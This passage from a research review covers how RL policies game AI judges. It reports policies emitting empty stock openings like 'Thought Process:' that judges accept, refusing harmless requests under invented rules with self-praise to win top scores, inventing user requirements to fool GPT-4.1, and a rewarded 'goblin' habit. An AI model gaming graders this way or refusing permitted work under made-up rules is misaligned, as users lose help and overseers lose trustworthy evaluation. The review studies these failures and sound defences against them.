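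Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems, using a program that marked answers correctly except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving at about 64%, compared with 86% under correct marking. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a computer program followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

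The initial error rate did not predict which would happen. The researchers attribute the difference to how often the word appeared at the start of training and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Limiting it to errors in one direction, such as overestimates, halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results. A developer who counts a judge's mistakes before training therefore learns little about how much harm they will do.

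A policy must also produce a cue before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the first flaw a policy exploits is usually one that it already triggers fairly often and that the judge often rewards. Either rate alone is a poorer predictor. They saw exploitation only on hard questions, and the formula for the advantage suggests why. An answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but +0.38 if the judge accepts seven of the eight. Training therefore strongly reinforces a trick that works on a question the policy cannot otherwise answer.

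### How often judges contradict themselves

Developers can detect some of a judge's errors without knowing the right verdicts, by checking whether the judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested 13 judges this way on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set, which makes them more like the group of answers in a GRPO step.

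In the study, each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and also scored each answer individually, twice. The study averaged the two scores and checked whether the judge preferred the higher-scoring answer in the direct comparison. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Changed its verdict when the order changed: easy set | Hard set | Scores agreed with comparisons: easy set | Hard set |
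|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 69% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 78% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 47% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% | 46% | 38% |

The 13 judges' scores agreed with their comparisons on 46% to 78% of the easy pairs and only 20% to 42% of the hard ones. Reversed preferences alone are unlikely to explain such low figures, since a judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would agree with its own scores about half the time. Many of the mismatches are probably pairs that got equal scores but a clear winner in the comparison, or different scores but a tie in the comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes this as a gap between comparisons that look decisive and scores that barely differ. A small bonus for a cue also has the most influence on GRPO in these near-ties.

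Randomness explains little of the inconsistency. In a separate check, the study repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and found that a verdict matched the judge's usual one about 97% of the time. If each verdict has a 3% chance of being unusual, chance should produce contradictions in at most about 6% of pairs when the order changes. The rates on the hard set were several times higher, from 25% to 57%, so most of these contradictions would recur if someone ran the judge again.

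A policy may be unable to exploit a judge's contradictions even if they recur. For example, a preference for the first answer is stable, but its effect may cancel out in training. The study did not look for wording or formatting that would reliably win. It found that judges were inconsistent partly because they changed their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge first wrote a rubric for the question and applied it to every pair, contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16%.

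Consistency checks can also be part of training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways and gives the reward less weight when the assessments suggest the reward is unreliable. In two test settings, this limited the influence of poorly supported scores. The method should help most with cues that raise one assessment but not the other. If bullet points raise both, the assessments will agree and the judge will look reliable.

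The same 13 judges also provide some evidence that written reasons affect verdicts. When they were not allowed to write reasons, 10 of the 13 contradicted themselves more often on the easy set when the order changed. For example, the share of pairs on which Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself rose from 22% to 36%.

On the hard set, only 7 of the 13 did so. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got much worse, from 41% to 65%, but DeepSeek-V3 improved from 47% to 35%. For 9 of the 13 judges, scores and comparisons agreed more often when the judge wrote no reasons. Written reasons therefore seem to affect the verdicts, at least for many judges, but they do not always make them more consistent.

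### Two judges with the same accuracy

Developers usually choose a judge for training by its accuracy, meaning how often its verdicts match human preferences. Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, compared RRM-32B, a model built for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model that was almost equally accurate. They used each judge to train a separate policy, starting from Qwen3-8B both times.

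The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer that another model had written in advance. The policy got a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 if not, with a penalty for answers that were much longer than the reference. Training used PPO, which compares each reward with an estimate of the policy's usual reward rather than with other answers in a group, so the worked example above doesn't apply directly. But a win-or-lose reward also magnifies small preferences, because bullet points that are just enough to decide a close comparison change the reward from −1 to +1.

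The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it did not reveal that one policy was getting worse. The average score across tests of science, coding, instruction following and general requests improved for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues compared each judge's critiques with *reference reasons*, written by people or by a stronger model. In their opening example, a user has frozen during a presentation and feels terrible. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list. The other discusses the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason given in its critique is the list format, whereas the reference reasons are about the reply's empathy.

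A *meta-judge*, a model that assesses another judge's critique, compared the critique with the reference reasons. It picked out the decisive factors in those reasons, checked whether the critique explicitly identified them, and passed or failed the critique. Vague remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed, were not enough to pass.

Lai and colleagues define two measures:

Spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose reasons fail / all correct verdicts

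Fidelity score = correct verdicts whose reasons pass / all verdicts

The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, that is 74.7% × (1 − 0.59), or 30.6%.

| Test set | Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
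| RewardBench 2 | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| PPE-Preference | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| PPE-Preference | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |

The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points, but RRM-32B's reasons failed far more often on all three sets. The researchers conclude that RRM-32B often relied on superficial features and that the policy learned to produce them.

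### Requiring the right reasons

Outcome-only training did not solve this problem and sometimes made it worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. This fits the fall in rationale consistency that Wang and colleagues measured. However, the smaller Qwen3-8B's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

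Lai and colleagues propose a stricter reward called R-Align. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict is correct and the meta-judge passes its reasons, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the 14-billion-parameter judge reached a fidelity score of 54.0% on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.1% after outcome-only training. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached 47.8%, compared with 40.4% after outcome-only training.

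The researchers then trained a policy with each judge and tested it on eight benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions, and have answers that a program can check. AI judges grade the other three: WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge. The table gives the average for each group, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge used to train the policy | Judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | Policy: five checkable benchmarks | Policy: three AI-graded benchmarks | Policy: all eight |
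|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

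R-Align gave the best overall average at both judge sizes, about two points above outcome-only training, but it did worse on some tests. With the smaller judge, the policy scored 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 30.3 after outcome-only training and 32.0 before any training. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, it scored 51.7, compared with 55.0 after outcome-only training. With the larger judge, it scored slightly lower than outcome-only training on the coding test LiveCodeBench, 49.4 against 50.1.

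All the improvement over the original policy came from the benchmarks that AI judges grade. On the checkable benchmarks, every trained policy scored somewhat lower on average than the original, though R-Align with the larger judge lost less than a point. The researchers attribute such losses to a known trade-off between training on human preferences and keeping specialized skills. That may well be right, but the evidence for better answers still comes mainly from other AI judges, which may share some of the training judges' preferences.

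### What the correlation rests on

The paper compares how well accuracy and the fidelity score predict a policy's average performance. A correlation of 1 for either measure would mean that it and average performance rise together in a straight line.

| Test set | Correlation of accuracy with policy performance | Correlation of fidelity score with policy performance |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
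| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

These correlations appear to rest on only seven judges, the six in the earlier table and RRM-32B. RRM-32B affects them strongly because its accuracy was ordinary but the policy trained with it collapsed. Without it, the published figures for the other six judges give a correlation on HelpSteer3 of 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score also has the higher correlation on RewardBench 2 (0.81 against 0.66) and PPE-Preference (0.92 against 0.65). It still looks like the better predictor, but accuracy looks much more useful than the headline comparison suggests. The six remaining judges are also all versions of two Qwen3 models, so they are hardly independent.

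Lai and colleagues go further and write that high spurious correctness directly drives the decline of policies. Their first comparison can't establish this, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ not only in their reasons but also in size and training, either of which could have made RRM-32B easier to exploit. A more direct test would identify the features RRM-32B rewarded and check whether they became more common in the policy's answers as it collapsed, but the paper reports no such analysis.

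The comparison between R-Align and outcome-only training is better evidence because both methods used the same starting models, preference data and settings. The effect is clearest with the smaller judge, whose accuracy was nearly identical under the two methods on all three test sets. The policy trained with the R-Align version still scored 2.1 points higher. With the larger judge, R-Align also raised accuracy, from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2, so better verdicts may explain part of the policy's gain.

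Even in this comparison, R-Align's gain may show only that a judge learns more from a strong teacher's explanations than from bare labels. R-Align used reasons that Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had written or compiled for every training example, while the outcome-only judge saw none of them. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of a two-point difference is due to chance.

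A judge with a higher fidelity score does not always train a better policy either. Outcome-only training lowered the larger judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 by 4.4 points, yet that judge trained a marginally better policy than the untrained Qwen3-14B did. Outcome-only training raised the smaller judge's fidelity score by 0.9 points, but the policy got slightly worse. These differences between policies are small enough to be noise, though the two-point gains from R-Align are not much larger.

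The measurement depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, it merged several human reviewers' comments into one set of reference reasons. For the other two test sets, it wrote a justification for the answer people had preferred. It then served as the meta-judge that compared every critique with these references. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge in the study, 5.6% on HelpSteer3 against 11.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It may have been the best judge, or, as meta-judge, it may have favored reasoning like its own. A human check of the meta-judge found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) but covered only 53 cases, all from one judge and one test set.

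### Bad reasons and unfaithful reasons

Despite its name, the fidelity score does not measure faithfulness, and neither does rationale consistency, because in both cases nobody changed the answers and reran the judge to see what its verdicts depended on.

In the example of the failed presentation, the meta-judge would fail the critique that credited the bulleted list even if the list was the real reason for the verdict. Spurious correctness therefore includes both critiques that accurately state a bad reason and critiques that give a made-up one.

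The reference reasons would not themselves count as faithful critiques. On two of the three test sets, Gemini 3 Pro was told which answer was preferred and asked to explain why it was better, citing tone, brevity or formatting if the answers did not differ in substance. Its explanations may be true and sensible, but they can't describe how it reached a verdict, because it did not have to choose between the answers.

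If the researchers' explanation of the collapse is right, RRM-32B's critiques were partly faithful. They argue that the judge rewarded superficial features and that its critiques revealed this before training began. The critiques could have revealed this only if their comments on superficial features were related to what influenced the verdicts. But poor critiques may just be a sign of a weak judge, and weak judges make poor training signals for many reasons. In that case, spurious correctness could predict a policy's performance without revealing anything about what the judge relied on.

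On either reading, a judge that favors bullet points but cites empathy in its critiques would get the same fidelity score as one that actually favors empathy, if their verdicts were equally accurate.

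## Two training runs in which models exploited their judges

Lai and colleagues found that a policy collapsed even though its judge had scored as well on benchmarks as a safer judge, but they could only infer what the policy had learned to exploit. Two other studies include text the policies wrote, which leaves less doubt about what they exploited. In one, a policy stopped answering questions and wrote stock opening phrases, which its judge marked correct. In the other, policies learned to write misleading text that won high scores from both the judges used in training and larger models.

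### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (the policy) on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. The judge's task was much easier than grading an essay. It received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and had to reply "yes" if the two answers matched and "no" otherwise. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and training reinforced those that the judge accepted.

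The policy's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, the KL divergence surged, which means the policy's choice of words had moved much further from that of the model it started as. A developer who watched only the reward might have thought training was going well.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, its entire response was "Thought Process:". In another 3%, it was "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and nearly all the rest were variations on these phrases. None of the published responses contained an answer, but the judge marked about 90% of them correct. Honest attempts would probably have scored lower, since a model of this size gets many questions wrong.

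### Ten empty answers and five benchmarks

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues collected ten responses that contain no answer. These were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the two openings that the collapsed policy favored, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each response as the answer to every question in five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning, while GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems of increasing difficulty.

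None of the responses answers anything, so a judge is wrong whenever it marks one correct. The table shows each judge's false positive rate, the percentage of these responses it marked correct, averaged over all ten.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
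| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |

On Multi-subject RLVR, the rates ranged from 66.2% for LLaMA3-70B to 0.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude accepted more than a quarter of the empty answers on MATH and AIME, so a developer who had tested it only on general questions would have underestimated its vulnerability.

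The averages also understate the risk, because a policy needs only one response that works. Claude accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of the GSM8K problems.

Agreement with people, the usual check on a judge, did not reveal the problem. On 500 answers that the researchers graded by hand, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the researchers more than Qwen2.5-7B did (0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet the 72B model accepted empty answers about five times as often. The 500 answers came from a model that was attempting the problems, whereas a policy in training can produce outputs that no ordinary test set contains.

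Blocking the ten responses would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for entries with similar meanings and tried a few on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

### Reasoning, voting and hiding the question

An obvious remedy is to have the judge generate reasoning before its verdict. Zhao and colleagues told judges to explain their comparison step by step, ran them five times on each response and took the majority verdict. In a separate test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table gives the false positive rates (%) for the two Qwen judges.

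| Benchmark | 72B: standard | 72B: reasoning and vote | 72B: no question | 7B: standard | 7B: reasoning and vote | 7B: no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

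Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge a great deal on general questions but made it slightly worse on two of the three mathematics benchmarks. They made the smaller judge worse on all five benchmarks, and on GSM8K its rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The experiment changed the prompt, the number of runs and the randomness of the output together, so it cannot show which of these caused the harm. Voting can remove only errors that vary from run to run, so it cannot correct a judge that accepts a colon every time.

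Removing the question worked much better, especially in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the problem itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution. A judge that does this will say "yes" whenever it solves the problem correctly, whatever the policy wrote. The researchers suspect that other large judges make the same mistake. Removing the question prevents it because the judge no longer has a problem to solve.

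This would also help explain an odd pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. Judges with 7 or 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 1.5 or 3 billion, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the test without the question only partly supports it.

Hiding the question makes open-ended answers harder to grade. A judge can compare two numbers without knowing the problem, but it often needs the question to decide whether an open-ended answer means the same thing as a reference worded differently. Even without seeing the question, the larger judge accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning. When there is no reference answer, as with most essays and advice, a judge that couldn't see the question would have nothing to compare the answer with.

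### A repair with 20,000 truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to train the weakness out of the judge. They drew 20,000 questions at random from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which usually announces what the solution will do without doing it. They labeled all 20,000 sentences "no", added them to the original set, and trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

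Averaged over five benchmarks, the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, and the larger one accepted 0.8%. None of the ten test responses was in the training data, so the judges had not memorized them. They also did not become too strict, since the smaller one's agreement with people was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

The truncated answers deserve only part of the credit, however. An earlier team had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 answers alone. The comparison suggests that ordinary training as a grader removed most of the problem, and the added sentences removed most of what was left:

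| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case matters more for reinforcement learning, and the extra sentences made a substantial difference there. But these sentences teach the judge to reject only one kind of empty answer. Zhao and colleagues say that phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might need similar treatment. They tested the repaired judges on fixed responses and ordinary answers, so their results don't show what a policy would learn to exploit if it trained against these judges for thousands of steps.

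### Newer judges and plausible wrong answers

The judges in that study are now old, and some newer ones are much harder to fool with a stock phrase. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 meaningless or manipulative responses, including "Thought process:" and a single opening brace. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of them. A small specialized judge, xVerify, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained against it learned to exploit it.

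Their results also suggest that Zhao and colleagues happened to have a policy prone to responses of this kind, as well as a judge vulnerable to them. Lyu and colleagues' own policy produced such responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and it exploited a vulnerable judge only after the researchers had deliberately added them to its earlier training data.

Two papers by other researchers still reported the problem in 2026. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes an early run in which the judge marked placeholder responses as correct, and the policy collapsed before completing one pass through its 100,000 training examples. In a test designed to expose such errors, the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* accepted 11.5% of responses that gave no final answer.

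Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a form of exploitation that is harder to spot than an empty response. The judges had no reference answer and only had to say whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. The table shows the results for the smaller of two policies on 200 problems held out of training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Answers that were correct, before → after |
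|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded this policy for answers that were actually correct, it made no clear progress but did not decline either. The judges' rewards therefore explain the declines but not the lack of improvement. A larger policy gained about five points with correct rewards and had no detectable gain with the judges' rewards. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less.

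Many of the accepted answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted it. Someone skimming the policy's answers would have noticed the collapse into "Thought Process:" within seconds but could easily have missed this addition error.

Fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive to a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide whether short answers to factual questions were correct, first without the reasoning that led to them and then with it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

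| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. Claude used the reasoning to find errors, but became so strict that it also rejected nearly half of the right answers. All the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger writer. Tu and colleagues think its reasoning looks convincing even when it is wrong.

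The researchers also disrupted the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. This suggests that fluency itself counted in an answer's favor. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to judges that do. But a policy that writes out its reasoning can become more fluent without becoming more accurate, and a weak judge will reward it for that.

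### Judges trained to imitate a stronger one

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, examined whether reasoning judges are harder to exploit. Since essays and advice have no answer key, the researchers declared one capable model, gpt-oss-120b, to be the standard. Its scores counted as the truth for the purposes of the experiment, which had three stages:

1. The standard judge scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, giving about 164,000 training examples.
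2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the standard judge's own reasoning, and then went through a round of reinforcement learning.
3. Each small judge supplied the reward for training policies, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B. The standard judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

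Training with every judge that did not reason ended in reward hacking. Most policies were getting the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the standard judge had dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop but did not prevent it. The researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but none prevented the drop.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem. The scores of policies trained with them rose with both judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly.

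When the researchers read 100 of the answers, they found that the policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B had largely stopped helping users. It consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for, and added text that praised the refusal and appeared to come from someone else. For example, the standard judge gave top marks to a refusal to write a 350-word essay about good habits.

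Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judges in their prompt to look for answers written to manipulate the score and to mark these as very poor, because they had seen similar tricks in early experiments. They then rewrote the prompt several times to catch this particular strategy, but the standard judge still failed to detect it.

### Agreement, rubrics and reasoning effort

The researchers varied the design of the small judges to find out why the reasoning judges had produced such high scores. For each judge, the table shows how closely it agreed with the standard judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies it trained.

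| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the standard judge | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
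| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length version |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still learned to exploit it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the one that had copied the standard judge's reasoning produced policies that the standard judge scored highly. The copying judge's reasoning also had to be long, and averaged about 980 tokens in the full-length version.

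Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective for training and that access to the standard judge's reasoning is essential. This is true if the goal is a high score from the standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. But the highest-scoring policies had stopped attempting the task, so the results could equally mean that judges that copied the standard judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses. A judge that reasons like gpt-oss-120b may be fooled by the same tricks, and a policy trained against it will learn tricks that also work on gpt-oss-120b. A policy trained against a judge with different weaknesses learns tricks that gpt-oss-120b can detect, so its score from gpt-oss-120b falls.

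The study does not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the falling scores were the more useful outcome for a developer, because they showed that something had gone wrong.

### High scores on a public benchmark

The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard v2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The researchers entered the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter scoring judge and a second Llama policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The scores below are win rates against the opponent, adjusted for style features such as length.

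| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

A small model from 2024 scored nearly as high as o3, one of the strongest models on the list. GPT-4.1 also ranked the small model far above GPT-4.1's own entry. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained with the comparing judge came first on both parts, with 99.2% and 97.2%.

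This policy usually did attempt the task, but it also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer happened to meet, repeatedly announced that the text had ended, and declared its own answer correct.

The result shows that the weakness extends beyond gpt-oss-120b, but not how far. OpenAI made both that model and GPT-4.1, so they may have more in common than two judges from different companies would. Policies trained from the two Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current judges may be harder to mislead in this way.

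### What the critiques revealed

In Zhao and colleagues' training run, the judge output only "yes" or "no", so an auditor had no critique to read. The exploit was discovered because the policy's answers had become so short.

The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper reproduces one of GPT-4.1's critiques. A user had asked for a Python script that takes a video and saves a screenshot every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then repeated the request with invented rules about headings, wording and how the response should end. The opponent, o3-mini, wrote a different script with instructions for using it.

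Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer before evaluating the others. GPT-4.1 did so, but its answer followed the invented rules and reproduced the policy's script. Its critique then listed those rules as the user's requirements, faulted o3-mini for breaking them, and rated the policy's answer significantly better.

This critique may well be faithful, since the formatting rules it cites probably did decide the verdict. But it is incorrect, because the user had set no such rules. It also praises the policy's answer for including nothing extra, although that answer contained several copies of the script and a long series of closing announcements.

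An experimenter could check the critique's faithfulness by deleting the invented rules from the policy's answer and running GPT-4.1 again. If o3-mini then won, the critique would have named the true cause. The experimenter could also delete only the self-praise and the closing announcements, which the critique never mentions as reasons. If this also changed the verdict, the critique would have left out part of what the verdict depended on. The paper reports neither test.

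The standard judge's reasoning about the refused essay is similar. The judge treats the invented prohibition as a real policy, concludes that refusing was correct, and reports no manipulative content. Anyone who compared this reasoning with the request would see the mistake, because neither the request nor the judge's instructions prohibit essays.

A policy can therefore exploit a judge even when the judge openly reports what its verdict is based on, so making critiques faithful would not prevent this. A judge that nobody has managed to game may still write unfaithful critiques. GPT-4o's critiques, for example, never mentioned the date labels that shifted its verdicts, though a policy usually can't exploit those labels.

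Unfaithful critiques make exploitation harder to notice. If GPT-4.1 had credited the policy with clear, well-organized code, an auditor would have had no reason to look for invented rules. Because GPT-4.1 listed those rules in its critique, the auditor only has to compare them with the user's request. But an auditor who read the critique without the request would have found it specific, well argued and consistent with the verdict.

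### A rewarded habit in released models

Any user would notice a model that answers every question with "Thought Process:", so exploits this extreme are unlikely to reach the public, but smaller habits can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Its use grew in later models and was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins.

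To find the cause, OpenAI compared the scores of training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions rose by almost the same proportion when it was inactive. The company suggests that later training helped spread the habit by reusing answers that contained it.

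The report calls the source a "reward signal" and does not say whether it was an AI judge or whether it produced any critiques. The investigation did not require critiques. It resembled a cue-swap test, although the answers also differed in other ways, and it depended on someone suspecting the word "goblin", which took a while. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

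## Ways to tie a verdict to reasons that can be checked

Researchers have tried to make critiques reliable enough for auditors to use. They have made judges quote evidence before choosing, trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist, split verdicts into yes-or-no decisions, and altered a stated reason to see whether the verdict changes. These methods catch different errors, and a judge can pass several of them and still write unfaithful critiques.

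### Quoting the evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues, who test judges by changing irrelevant labels, call the property they look for *cue invariance*. Let X be the texts under comparison, C the labels attached to them, r the verdict and e the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if two things hold for fixed X:

Probability of r given X and C = probability of r given X

Average of φ(e) given X and C = average of φ(e) given X

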